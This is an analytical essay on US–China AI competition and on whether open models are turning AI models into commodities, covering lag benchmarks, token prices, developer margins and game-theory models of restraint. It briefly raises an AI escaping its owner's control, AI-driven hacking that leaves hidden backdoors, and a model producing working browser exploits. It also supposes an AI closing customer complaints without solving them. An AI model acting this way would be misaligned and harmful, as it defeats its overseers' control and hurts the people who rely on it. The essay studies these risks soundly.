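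Transformer reports that Chinese officials see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government also hasn't tried to centralize computing power, though a serious state project to build AGI would require it. CNAS is less sure. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it isn't the main goal for China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley.

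This evidence is about what the Chinese government wants now. It doesn't show what superintelligence could do, and a government can change its mind. Schneider says in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models, It’s About Compute* that the Trump administration didn't take the stranger possibilities of AI seriously before Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the Chinese still don't.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

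In Aschenbrenner's argument, the fast jump comes from AI doing AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong on this point and write that, if they are, some of AI's effects might arrive suddenly.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked Narayanan to imagine AI companies giving their own systems broad authority, with AI leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said this would worry him, and would be very strong evidence that would substantially change his views. But he also predicted that the effects on everyone else would be gradual, whatever happened inside the companies.

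Since then, AI companies have handed a lot of research work to AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It's also a limited step towards what Cotra described, because people still supervised the work and the figure doesn't cover the company's money or purchasing.

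Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The two findings are consistent. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which is about 1.35 when *s* is 26%. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed, and 90% to raise it tenfold.

This formula is only a rough guide, since AI also speeds up work that people lead, and experiments take time and computing power whoever designs them. But it shows why a company can hand over a quarter of its research to AI without anything like an intelligence explosion. The outlook is less reassuring, because the share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months and the formula's result rises steeply as *s* approaches 100%.

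Even a feedback loop in which AI improves itself might not produce a lasting lead. Arbel and Tokson argue that the lead would last only if self-improvement brought exponential growth. Otherwise, rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth would be exponential, because each further gain in AI performance usually takes a much larger increase in computing power, and they expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the final limits.

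But exponential growth wouldn't be enough for the leader to pull away. Suppose that AI capability, on some suitable scale, grows tenfold each year in both countries. A country six months behind would always have about a third of the leader's capability, because six months of growth multiplies capability by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. To pull away, the leader's growth rate would have to keep rising, and if its capability hit a limit, the follower would catch up. The leader could still use its threefold advantage to attack before the follower caught up, which is what Aschenbrenner fears.

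Faster AI research also does not necessarily mean equally fast weapons development. The *k* in the Gulf War calculation depends on how quickly a country can test new weapons, build them in large numbers and train people or machines to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove most of these delays, but acknowledges some frictions. So far, the evidence shows AI doing much more research inside a leading company, but it does not show an arms industry running at ten times its usual speed.

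### A few months of better hacking

Hacking may be the best example of a valuable but not decisive advantage. A guest on Luisa Rodriguez's podcast expects militaries to adopt AI fastest in cyberwarfare, because it takes place inside computers, where AI already works, and doesn't depend on logistics as physical warfare does. He prefers to call the contest between America and China an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, since AI makes up only about 1% of the US Department of Defense's budget.

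A lead of a few months could matter in cyberattacks because many of them depend on flaws the defender doesn't know about. Suppose one country has a model that finds such flaws much better than any other model. Its intelligence agency could break into foreign networks, copy what it wants and leave hidden ways back in. It could also repair its own country's software first. Once a rival had a similar model, it could find and fix many of the same flaws, but it couldn't take back the stolen information and might never find every hidden way in.

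The advantage of being first is temporary, but its results can last. Like a better fighter jet, it is strategically valuable even if it hardly changes the balance of power.

The leader would struggle to turn this advantage into dominance. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems, like America's and Russia's, aren't connected to networks, so hackers can't easily disrupt them. A country that had lost control of its power grid could still threaten nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner's scenario requires either hacking that could shut down whole militaries or new weapons that could stop nuclear missiles.

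Defenders can use AI as well. Narayanan told Cotra that they can scan for weaknesses automatically, and that a well-designed system has several layers of protection. He said people who expect attackers to win forget this, and often imagine a system with a million possible weak points, of which an attacker needs only one. In April 2025, he thought the world was in "a pretty good place" on cybersecurity. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so his judgment is weak evidence about the situation now.

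Narayanan's proposed test is still useful. He wanted researchers to regularly set automated attackers against automated defenders and track how the balance changed as both improved. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran such a contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, and as far as he knew nobody had repeated it. He said that if attackers gained more from each new model, that would be evidence in favor of slowing AI development at some level of capability. Such an advantage for attackers would also make a short lead more valuable to a spy agency.

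Private companies are part of this contest, because a company that improves its model only to sell it may also give its government a better weapon. Tarun Chhabra, who advised the Biden White House on technology, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that China's large cloud companies provide computing and cybersecurity services to the country's security agencies. He expects them to supply AI in the same way.

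Open models do less to shrink a prize of this kind. A free model can destroy the profit on a similar closed one, but an agency doesn't need to make a profit. It values having something its rivals lack, and a free model takes that away only when it is about as good as the one the agency uses. How long the agency's advantage lasts therefore depends partly on how far open models trail in hacking. A shorter lead might be less valuable, but it could also push the agency to act sooner.

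### When a decisive prize isn't worth racing for

Even if the no-dominance premise is false, and the first country to build superintelligence could defeat all the others, it wouldn't follow that countries should race.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes between people who are racing and a situation that rewards racing. Chess champions who play hard are still making a mistake if all the prizes are for checkers. She imagines cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city worried about its neighbours' horses isn't obviously safer if it brings in the biggest one itself.

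Grace argues that developers use the race to justify imposing risks on other people and giving up on agreements with rivals, and that both excuses work only if going fast is really in a developer's own interest. Even if it isn't, a government will still hurry if it is confident that it can control its AI or that its rival will hurry.

Katzke and Futerman argue in more detail that a technology powerful enough to justify a race would threaten the winning country in three ways.

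1. *War.* A nuclear power that saw a rival about to gain complete dominance might attack its data centres and chip factories first. If spying worked well, the rival could keep up by stealing research, so the race would gain little. If spying failed, the rival would have more reason to attack.
2. *Loss of control.* An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat its owner's. It would have to improve extremely fast to gain such a lead, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.
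3. *Concentrated power.* Whoever controlled the AI would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners. An American victory could therefore end American democracy.

A rival might hold back from attacking if it thought it could win the race itself. But then the race would have to be close, and neither side could slow down for safety without risking a loss. This is a good objection to Aschenbrenner, who wants America to have a lead of about two years, partly so that it can spend six months of it on safety work. That same lead would give China the most reason to attack.

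Aschenbrenner would reply that the alternative, a treaty, is worse. He thinks it would be very unstable, because each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to. Katzke and Futerman answer that countries could verify a ban, because a superintelligence project would need so much infrastructure that others could detect it.

They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in the paper fits this description only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair.) If *q* is the probability that the other country holds back, the average payoff is 10*q* for holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, for racing. With these payoffs,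 holding back is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, so a country needs only a little trust in the other to hold back.

The numbers are invented, however, and another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose America sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If America thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, it will build. It should hold back only if it thinks China is less likely to go ahead than its own project is to end in disaster. This calculation ignores the risks of war and concentrated power, which would count against building.

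### What would make restraint stable

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describe a more general version of this choice in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In their model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gets *A*, and the other gets *B* because it can adopt the technology later. If either country speeds up, both lose *c* because of the extra risk of disaster. When only one speeds up, the slower country has a probability *x* of being first, where *x* is less than a half. When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.

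A country that speeds up while its rival stays at the normal pace raises its chance of being first from a half to 1 − *x*. That increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and speeding up costs *c*. If the gain is larger than the cost, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both speed up even though both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is larger, restraint is stable because neither country gains by breaking it.

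But racing is also stable. A country whose rival has already sped up will bear *c* whatever it does, so it may as well speed up too and improve its chances. A country that fears its rival is speeding up has the same reason to speed up. This supports Arbel and Tokson's warning that talk of a race can create one.

The model shows how the normal technology view could help. If the second country loses little, because it can copy AGI and adopt it just as well, *A* − *B* is small. Suppose that *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 20. With *A* − *B* at 100, speeding up is worth 30 and both countries race. If *A* − *B* falls to 50, speeding up is worth only 15 and restraint becomes possible. The countries would still have to reach an agreement, and each would have to check that the other was keeping it.

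Abraham and colleagues note that their model treats building AGI and spreading it through the economy as one activity, although America may care more about building it and China more about spreading it. The model also assumes that both countries see the same risks, but a government that expects to keep control of its AI would set *c* much lower.

In another version, the two countries invest round after round until one of them builds AGI, and they earn ordinary returns along the way. Let *p* be the probability that nobody builds it in a given round. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival does the same earns *C* in that round, and a country that speeds up alone earns *F*. Restraint is stable if

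((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

Abraham and colleagues say that restraint is easier when AGI is probably far off, because the returns before it arrives then matter more. But that helps only if going slowly earns more than speeding up. If speeding up earns more, *F* is larger than *C*, and a long wait for AGI makes restraint harder. A country might then race for years for the profits alone, without expecting a decisive advantage.

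## How far AI models have become a commodity

Open models can eliminate the profit in the AI race only if buyers treat them as good substitutes for closed models. No single number measures how far buyers already do, and each of the usual indicators can be misleading.

### How far open models trail

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open AI models were on average four months behind the world's best models, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into one capabilities index. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than the best open model available that day. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the average lag was three months.

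The test favors open models. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores. It counted an open model as caught up if that model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

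The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested them on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and on longer attacks on simulated company networks. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the network attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

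The lag in hacking may have stopped shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a separate index of hacking ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

All these lags measure the age of the closed models that open ones can match now, which is a poor guide to how long today's leader will stay ahead. AISI warns that GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) shows the same problem on a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 already scored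 60.

Another approach is to time how long each breakthrough stays exclusive to closed models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Going by release dates, open models took about 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents.

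Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are little evidence for a trend, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, another early model of the agent era. Closed developers have also sped up, with OpenAI and Anthropic releasing a new model every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 213 days in the first. By the time an open model matches a breakthrough, the developer that made the breakthrough and its closest rival may have released two or three better models. Open models can therefore match breakthroughs sooner while their average lag in Epoch's index stays the same or grows.

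### What a fixed ability costs

Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. If models are becoming interchangeable, the price of a given ability should fall quickly. Researchers agree that it has fallen but disagree widely about how fast.

Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on one of six benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from the MIT FutureTech research group, also estimated the price of a given level of performance. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 list prices from across the whole market to track the cost of models of equal capability from month to month. Zhu also reports an estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who counted every token a model needs to finish a task.

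| Estimate | What it tracks | Period | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token of the cheapest model with a given score | To early 2025 | 50-fold (median), with a range of 9- to 900-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given benchmark performance | To 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost of completing a task at a given level | Since 2023 | About 13-fold |
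| Zhu | Price per token at constant capability, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold, or about 40% |

Epoch's method picks out the steepest price drops. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. Less than two years later, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4's score on a test of general knowledge for 18 cents per million tokens. But a buyer who needs a model to do more than match that one score may not be able to use the cheapest one, and most models on sale are not the cheapest of their kind.

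The choice of models can't explain the whole difference. Zhu also estimated prices for only the cheapest models above a capability threshold, and these fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold, which is still far slower than 50-fold. Price falls may have slowed, since Epoch's data end in early 2025, about when the period of Zhu's main estimates begins. In Zhu's main index, prices did not fall between January and July 2026. But Zhu's estimates for longer periods, which start in 2024, don't show a faster fall, though they are very uncertain.

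Zhu's figure is uncertain too. Some developers may have trained their models on the benchmark questions, which would make new models look like better value than they are. The estimated annual fall ranged from 29% to 59%, depending on which benchmarks Zhu trusted and how Zhu handled errors in them. The data also contain only list prices, so they miss any private discounts to large customers.

Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and such prices fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came when developers released a better model at a similar price, or a similar model for less. Half of it came in two months of 2025, February and September. DeepSeek's R1, an open model, contributed about a third of February's fall. But OpenAI's small closed models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, contributed most of September's, and two similar OpenAI models accounted for nearly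 all of another large fall in May.

Open models are not the only cause of cheaper AI. OpenAI may have released its small models partly to compete with open ones, but it also had closed rivals. Prices can also fall without reducing profit margins if chips improve or smaller models can do the same work. Epoch looked for evidence that lower margins had caused the price falls in its data, but found no clear sign of it.

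### Why a cheap token can be expensive

A buyer wants a finished task, and the task's cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. If the price per token halves but the model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more.

Reasoning models write long hidden notes before they answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that this hidden reasoning accounted for 94.7% of the cost in the median run. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites an experiment with 336 comparisons between models. In about a third of them, the model with the lower list price cost more.

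Sometimes the difference favours the buyer. Epoch AI compared two models that each solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only 5 million that December. The total cost fell about threefold, even though each token cost nearly three times as much. From this and other evidence, Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year.

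Zhu could not tell whether the cost per task had risen or fallen. The token counts all came from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number of tokens in earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman had identified as the cheapest for some level of performance. Zhu's result therefore does not contradict the much faster decline they found, but it means that a fall in token prices is weak evidence that work has become cheaper.

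### The premium for the best model

Equally good models that sell at very different prices are not yet commodities. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6, a closed model, cost $15.17 per task, about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2 at $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 28 cents. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so they don't show what most buyers choose to pay, and they cover only hacking tasks.

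Whether an expensive model is worth its premium depends on the value of the task. Suppose it costs $15 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while a cheap model costs $6 and succeeds 80% of the time. If success is worth $150, the expensive model is the better choice, with an average net gain of $120 against $114. If success is worth $20, the cheap model is better, with an average net gain of $10 against $3. The extra 10 percentage points justify the extra $9 only when success is worth more than $90. A software company would therefore pay for the expensive model to fix a serious bug, but a shop would use the cheap one to sort customer emails.

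Last year's AI ability can become very cheap while the newest models stay expensive. Suppose that each new generation of models launches at a price *P*, and that the price of any given ability then falls by a factor of *r* each year. An ability that is *t* years old costs *P*/*r*^*t*. If *P* is $10 and *r* is 10, a year-old ability costs $1 and a two-year-old one costs 10 cents, but a customer who always buys the newest model keeps paying $10. Zhu's data fit this pattern, because the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year while the price of a given level of ability fell.

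Benchmarks don't measure everything people pay for. Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. They give two reasons: public benchmarks are easy to train for, and Anthropic has built better products around its model, such as the coding agent Claude Code. The second reason means that customers may be paying part of the premium for the product rather than the model.

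### Revenue and market share

Many buyers are paying the premium. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, at more than $65 billion in August 2026. Nearly all of it was added after the general release of Claude Code in May 2025. The figure is unaudited. Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, reported a similar figure for the end of July.

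OpenAI's revenue is less certain. Axios reported in late September, also from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. A report in August had put it at just over $40 billion. Revenue could have risen that much in about seven weeks, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Anthropic reached this level of revenue while open models that could do some of the same work sold for much less. Together, the revenue and the price gap are stronger evidence that models differ from commodities than high revenue alone, since oil companies also have enormous sales.

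Valuations are a worse guide than revenue. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) points out that the companies investing in AI developers often sell them computing power too. Amazon, for example, invested $8 billion in Anthropic, earned money from Anthropic's use of its data centres, and later valued its stake at $60.6 billion, based partly on its own assumptions. Investors like Amazon have less reason than others to worry about how much a developer spends.

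Grogan goes much further, arguing that models were already commodities by March 2026 because open ones had reached the frontier and the cost of running them was approaching zero. The lag and price data don't support this. Grogan also takes DeepSeek's $6 million training figure, which left out most of its costs, as proof that American developers didn't need to spend billions. Circular investment also can't explain why outside customers are buying so much from Anthropic.

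Market shares would show whether buyers were moving to open models, but the companies publish few comparable figures. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That was twice the volume that OpenAI's paid interface for developers had handled at the end of March. The OpenAI figure is about five months older and leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly.

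A company's share of tokens can also differ greatly from its share of revenue. If one company processes twice as many tokens as another but charges a tenth as much for each, it earns a fifth as much. Open models could therefore process most of the world's tokens while closed developers collect most of the revenue.

### How easily buyers can switch

How hard it is to switch models is the least measured indicator. Switching can be as simple as sending requests to a different address. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, automatically moves customers to another supplier of the same model when one fails or a cheaper one appears. But switching can be harder for a company that has written its instructions for one model, tested its software with it and trained its staff on a particular product. The company may also need a contract that guarantees reliability and confidentiality.

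Zhu found some evidence that buyers favour models that offer better value. Among 56 models on OpenRouter in 2025, the price of a given level of capability seemed to fall faster when the index gave more weight to heavily used models. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and OpenRouter users are probably unusually willing to switch models. Zhu also cites a study by Demirer and colleagues that used OpenRouter and Microsoft data and found that models of similar capability sold at very different prices. Such differences should shrink in a commodity market where switching is easy.

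The number of customers who switch to open models could still understate these models' influence. The blog essay *Open weights are quietly closing up* argues that the threat of switching keeps prices down even if few customers act on it. It predicts that if the leading developers raised their prices fivefold overnight, many customers with simple needs would move to open models. It compares these models to generic medicines, which push down the price of old drugs and make companies look for new ones. This is plausible, but the essay offers no data on how many customers could switch or how quickly.

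### Developers can stop publishing their weights

Open models stay close to the frontier only if someone keeps paying to train them and then gives them away. Meta did this for years, and its LLaMA models started much of the open-model movement. But when it released Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the weights private. Epoch AI lists the model as available only through Meta's paid or hosted services.

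Alibaba, one of China's most important open developers, has also kept some of its strongest models closed. Epoch lists an earlier Qwen3 model as open without restrictions, but it lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as closed. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 before publishing its weights, and AISI was still waiting for them when it wrote its report on hacking. A delay of a few weeks lets a developer sell access for a while without competition from other companies running the same model.

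The evidence on licences is less certain. According to the blog essay, the licence for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently, but Epoch classifies K2.6 as unrestricted. Even if the essay is right, this condition would affect only very large companies and would not stop them from using the model.

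Other developers have become more open. According to Epoch's list, DeepSeek restricted the use of V3, released in December 2024, but not of the much stronger V4-Pro, released in April 2026. Z.ai also released GLM-5 without restrictions. So the retreat from openness is only partial, and a company that withholds one model may still publish others.

The essay's explanation is that these models are expensive to train and their makers need to earn money. If the best developers stopped publishing models, the existing ones would remain available because nobody can recall downloaded copies. But without new releases, a four-month lag would grow to 16 months within a year. Closed developers might still compete on price, so customers would not necessarily face a monopoly, but they would lose the option of leaving closed developers altogether.

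### Which parts are commodities now

The most commoditized work is what leading models could already do in early 2025, such as translating ordinary text, summarizing documents and answering simple questions. Many suppliers can do this work at very low prices, and open models that have already been downloaded will keep it cheap even if their makers release no new ones.

Supervised programming and shorter technical tasks are partly commoditized. Open models are good enough for much of this work, but closed models still sell at several times the price, so buyers evidently don't see the two as interchangeable. Some of these tasks are also dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

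AI models that can do long, difficult work with little supervision are not a commodity yet. For this work, a small difference in reliability can be worth far more to buyers than the difference in price, and they often want a complete product such as Claude Code. But open models keep catching up. By the summer of 2026, they could do much of what the best closed models could do at the end of 2025, so a developer that wants to keep charging a premium has to keep releasing something better.

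## How much of the profit open models remove

The open-model premise relies on Bertrand competition, a theory named after the 19th-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose two companies sell access to identical AI models, and processing a million tokens costs each of them $2. If one charges $10, the other can charge $9 and take every customer. They keep undercutting each other until both charge $2, their marginal cost, which is the cost of serving one more unit. At that price, neither company recovers any of its training costs. Economists call this result a paradox because two sellers are enough to produce it.

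An open model creates these conditions almost automatically, since any cloud company can run it and they all sell the same thing. The developer of a better closed model partly avoids them, because it can still charge more for the higher quality.

### What a shorter lag would cost a developer

Suppose a developer's new closed model earns a premium of $1 billion a month, after running costs, until an open model matches it. With a lag of four months, the developer earns $4 billion, and with a lag of two months, $2 billion. If the model costs $3 billion to build, the developer makes $1 billion in the first case and loses $1 billion in the second. Halving the lag halves the income but turns the profit into a loss, because the cost of building the model stays the same.

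This example is the most convincing case for the open-model premise, but it assumes that the open model is the first to match the closed one. If a closed rival catches up after one month and starts a price war, the developer earns $1 billion whether open models are two months behind or four. The leading closed developers overtake each other every month or two, so competition between them may remove much of the premium before an open model catches up.

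Open models would still make it harder for closed developers to keep their prices high together, as Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo point out in their Silicon Continent essay. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The example also assumes that every customer leaves as soon as a free alternative appears. Suppose instead that some customers find it hard to switch, so a quarter of the premium survives for another year. That adds $250 million a month for 12 months, or $3 billion. The developer now earns $5 billion with a two-month lag, which once again makes the model worth building. Even a modest amount of such lock-in can therefore matter more than a two-month lead.

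### How earlier builders of infrastructure lost their profits

Narayanan and Kapur compared AI with six industries that needed expensive infrastructure: railroads, electricity, telecommunications, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and commercial aviation. In most of them, the builders created enormous value but kept little of it. During the late 1990s, telecom companies expanded their capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit, which often doesn't cover their cost of capital, although cheap flights have helped many kinds of business.

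High early returns do not prevent later losses. Capital invested in American railroads returned an estimated 15% a year through 1860, counting indirect returns, because demand exceeded capacity. After capacity caught up, many railroads went bankrupt. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapur give little weight to AI developers' latest profits or losses.

Cloud computing and chip manufacturing did better. Cloud companies charge customers for moving data out, sign them to spending commitments and sell services that are hard to replace. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips. So an infrastructure company can stay profitable if it has little competition or becomes more like a software company. Business software has earned gross margins of 75% or more for decades, because another copy costs nothing to make and customers struggle to leave.

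Six industries are a small sample, and the reason for the low profits is disputed. Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's at Princeton, thinks regulation was the main reason railroads and electric and telecom companies couldn't keep more of the profit. If he is right, lightly regulated AI developers might do better. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, he points out that investors lost money when the earlier bubbles burst but society kept the benefits. He fears that AI won't follow this pattern.

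Narayanan and Kapur therefore also appeal to Bertrand's theory. They argue that selling access to models fits its conditions unusually well:

- Rival models are much alike. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier, public benchmarks make this visible, and open models are good enough for a growing share of uses.
- The leading developers have similar costs, because new methods spread quickly.
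- Each developer can serve customers anywhere, whereas many railroads had local monopolies.
- Developers can change prices freely, and competition from weaker models makes collusion unlikely.
- Customers can switch easily, with the help of tools that work with any developer's models.

The claim that models are alike is the weakest, because many buyers still pay several times more for the best closed ones. A shortage of computing power also prevents developers from serving everyone who wants their models. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to end.

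They also argue that developers can't make up for thin margins by selling more. Forecasts put total investment in AI infrastructure at $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. Recovering $4 trillion over five years takes $800 billion a year. If only 5% of revenue is available for this, revenue has to reach $16 trillion a year. Recovering $8 trillion would take revenue of $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's current economic output.

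They call a 5% margin generous because airlines earn less. But an airline's net margin is what remains after it has paid for its planes, while here the 5% has to pay for the data centres. The fair comparison is with an airline's margin before the cost of planes, which is higher. The result also depends heavily on the margin. At 50%, developers and their suppliers would need $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion a year in revenue, which is still far above what AI companies earn now but no longer absurd. The calculation shows that the investment can't pay off if model access becomes a true commodity, but not that it will become one.

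### The upgrade treadmill

Large training runs still produce better models, so each developer has to spend more than its revenue on the next one. Narayanan and Kapur call this the upgrade treadmill, and they expect the price of access to models to fall towards marginal cost when it slows.

Until then, a leading developer can't stop training and collect its profits, because rivals would soon match its best model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare this with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent all its revenue from the scanner on staying ahead. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed a rescue. AI developers' costs rise even faster. Silicon Continent cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the successor to a $1 billion model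 would cost almost $6 billion two years later.

Anthropic's finances in early 2026 fit this description. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a few months. According to Silicon Continent, Anthropic told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of about $559 million, an operating margin of only 5%. The gross margin leaves out training and research, so the two figures together suggest that customers were paying far more than it cost to run the models, and that Anthropic was spending nearly all of the difference.

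This comparison is rough, because one number is an outside estimate and the other is a company forecast. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's accounting methods were unclear and that the company expected to return to losses later in the year. But a low profit now does not mean that large profits are out of reach, because developers may be spending today's premium on the chance of a larger one.

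### Selling things that are hard to leave

Narayanan and Kapur see two ways for AI developers to escape the commodity trap. A developer could gain something like a monopoly, which they consider unlikely, or move "up the stack" into products and services that use its models.

AI developers already sell products built on their models, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. The next step is software that works inside a company's own records. Developers also send engineers to redesign a customer's work around AI, sometimes with help from consulting firms.

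At the top are "digital workers", AI agents that a company would use more like employees than tools. Narayanan and Kapur give the example of Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. An agent that worked with every team could learn things about a company that nobody had written down, and might become almost impossible to replace. Developers would then compete for what firms spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. But the same features would make firms wary of buying such agents, so this is also the most speculative way for developers to protect their profits from open models.

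These plans weaken the open-model premise because a free model replaces only part of what the customer buys. A company that downloads a model as good as Claude still has to rebuild everything it had connected to Claude. Narayanan and Kapur consider several moats that could keep customers from leaving, but doubt most of them.

*Accumulated data and customization.* An AI system becomes harder to replace as it stores more of a company's past conversations, documents and procedures. But most of the valuable data sits in older systems from companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, where AI developers can't easily reach it. The developers could try to control the agents that connect these systems, but if open standards make those agents easy to swap, the profit may go to the customers or to the firms that install the agents.

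Windows became more valuable as more people wrote programs for it, but AI has nothing comparable yet. OpenAI's store for customized chatbots failed, and extensions for Claude are too simple to keep customers from leaving. Developers could also improve their models with customers' private data, which would attract more customers and bring in more data. Most companies refuse to allow this, but Narayanan and Kapur note that a developer may need only one willing customer in each industry.

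*Contracts and bundles.* Developers can offer discounts for long commitments, but experienced buyers will insist on being able to leave, and competition authorities can easily spot restrictive contracts. Bundling is more powerful. Microsoft can include an AI assistant in office software that a company already buys, so the assistant seems free and an open model has no price advantage. But OpenAI and Anthropic lack such established software businesses, and they often rent computing power from the companies that have them.

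*Habits and trust.* Workers may lose the ability to do a task without AI while becoming skilled with one company's product. Some users also become attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after such users protested its withdrawal. Buyers of writing or professional advice may be unable to judge its quality even after receiving it, so they stay with a supplier they trust, as they do with lawyers. Narayanan and Kapur call this last effect more speculative.

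*Charging for results.* A developer could charge for each customer complaint its AI resolves, or take a share of the money the AI saves. It would then earn more when its AI was more valuable, even if the AI became cheaper to run. But results are hard to measure and easy to manipulate. A customer paying per complaint could combine several problems into one complaint, and the developer could close complaints without solving them. This kind of pricing also works only if the customer can't easily go elsewhere.

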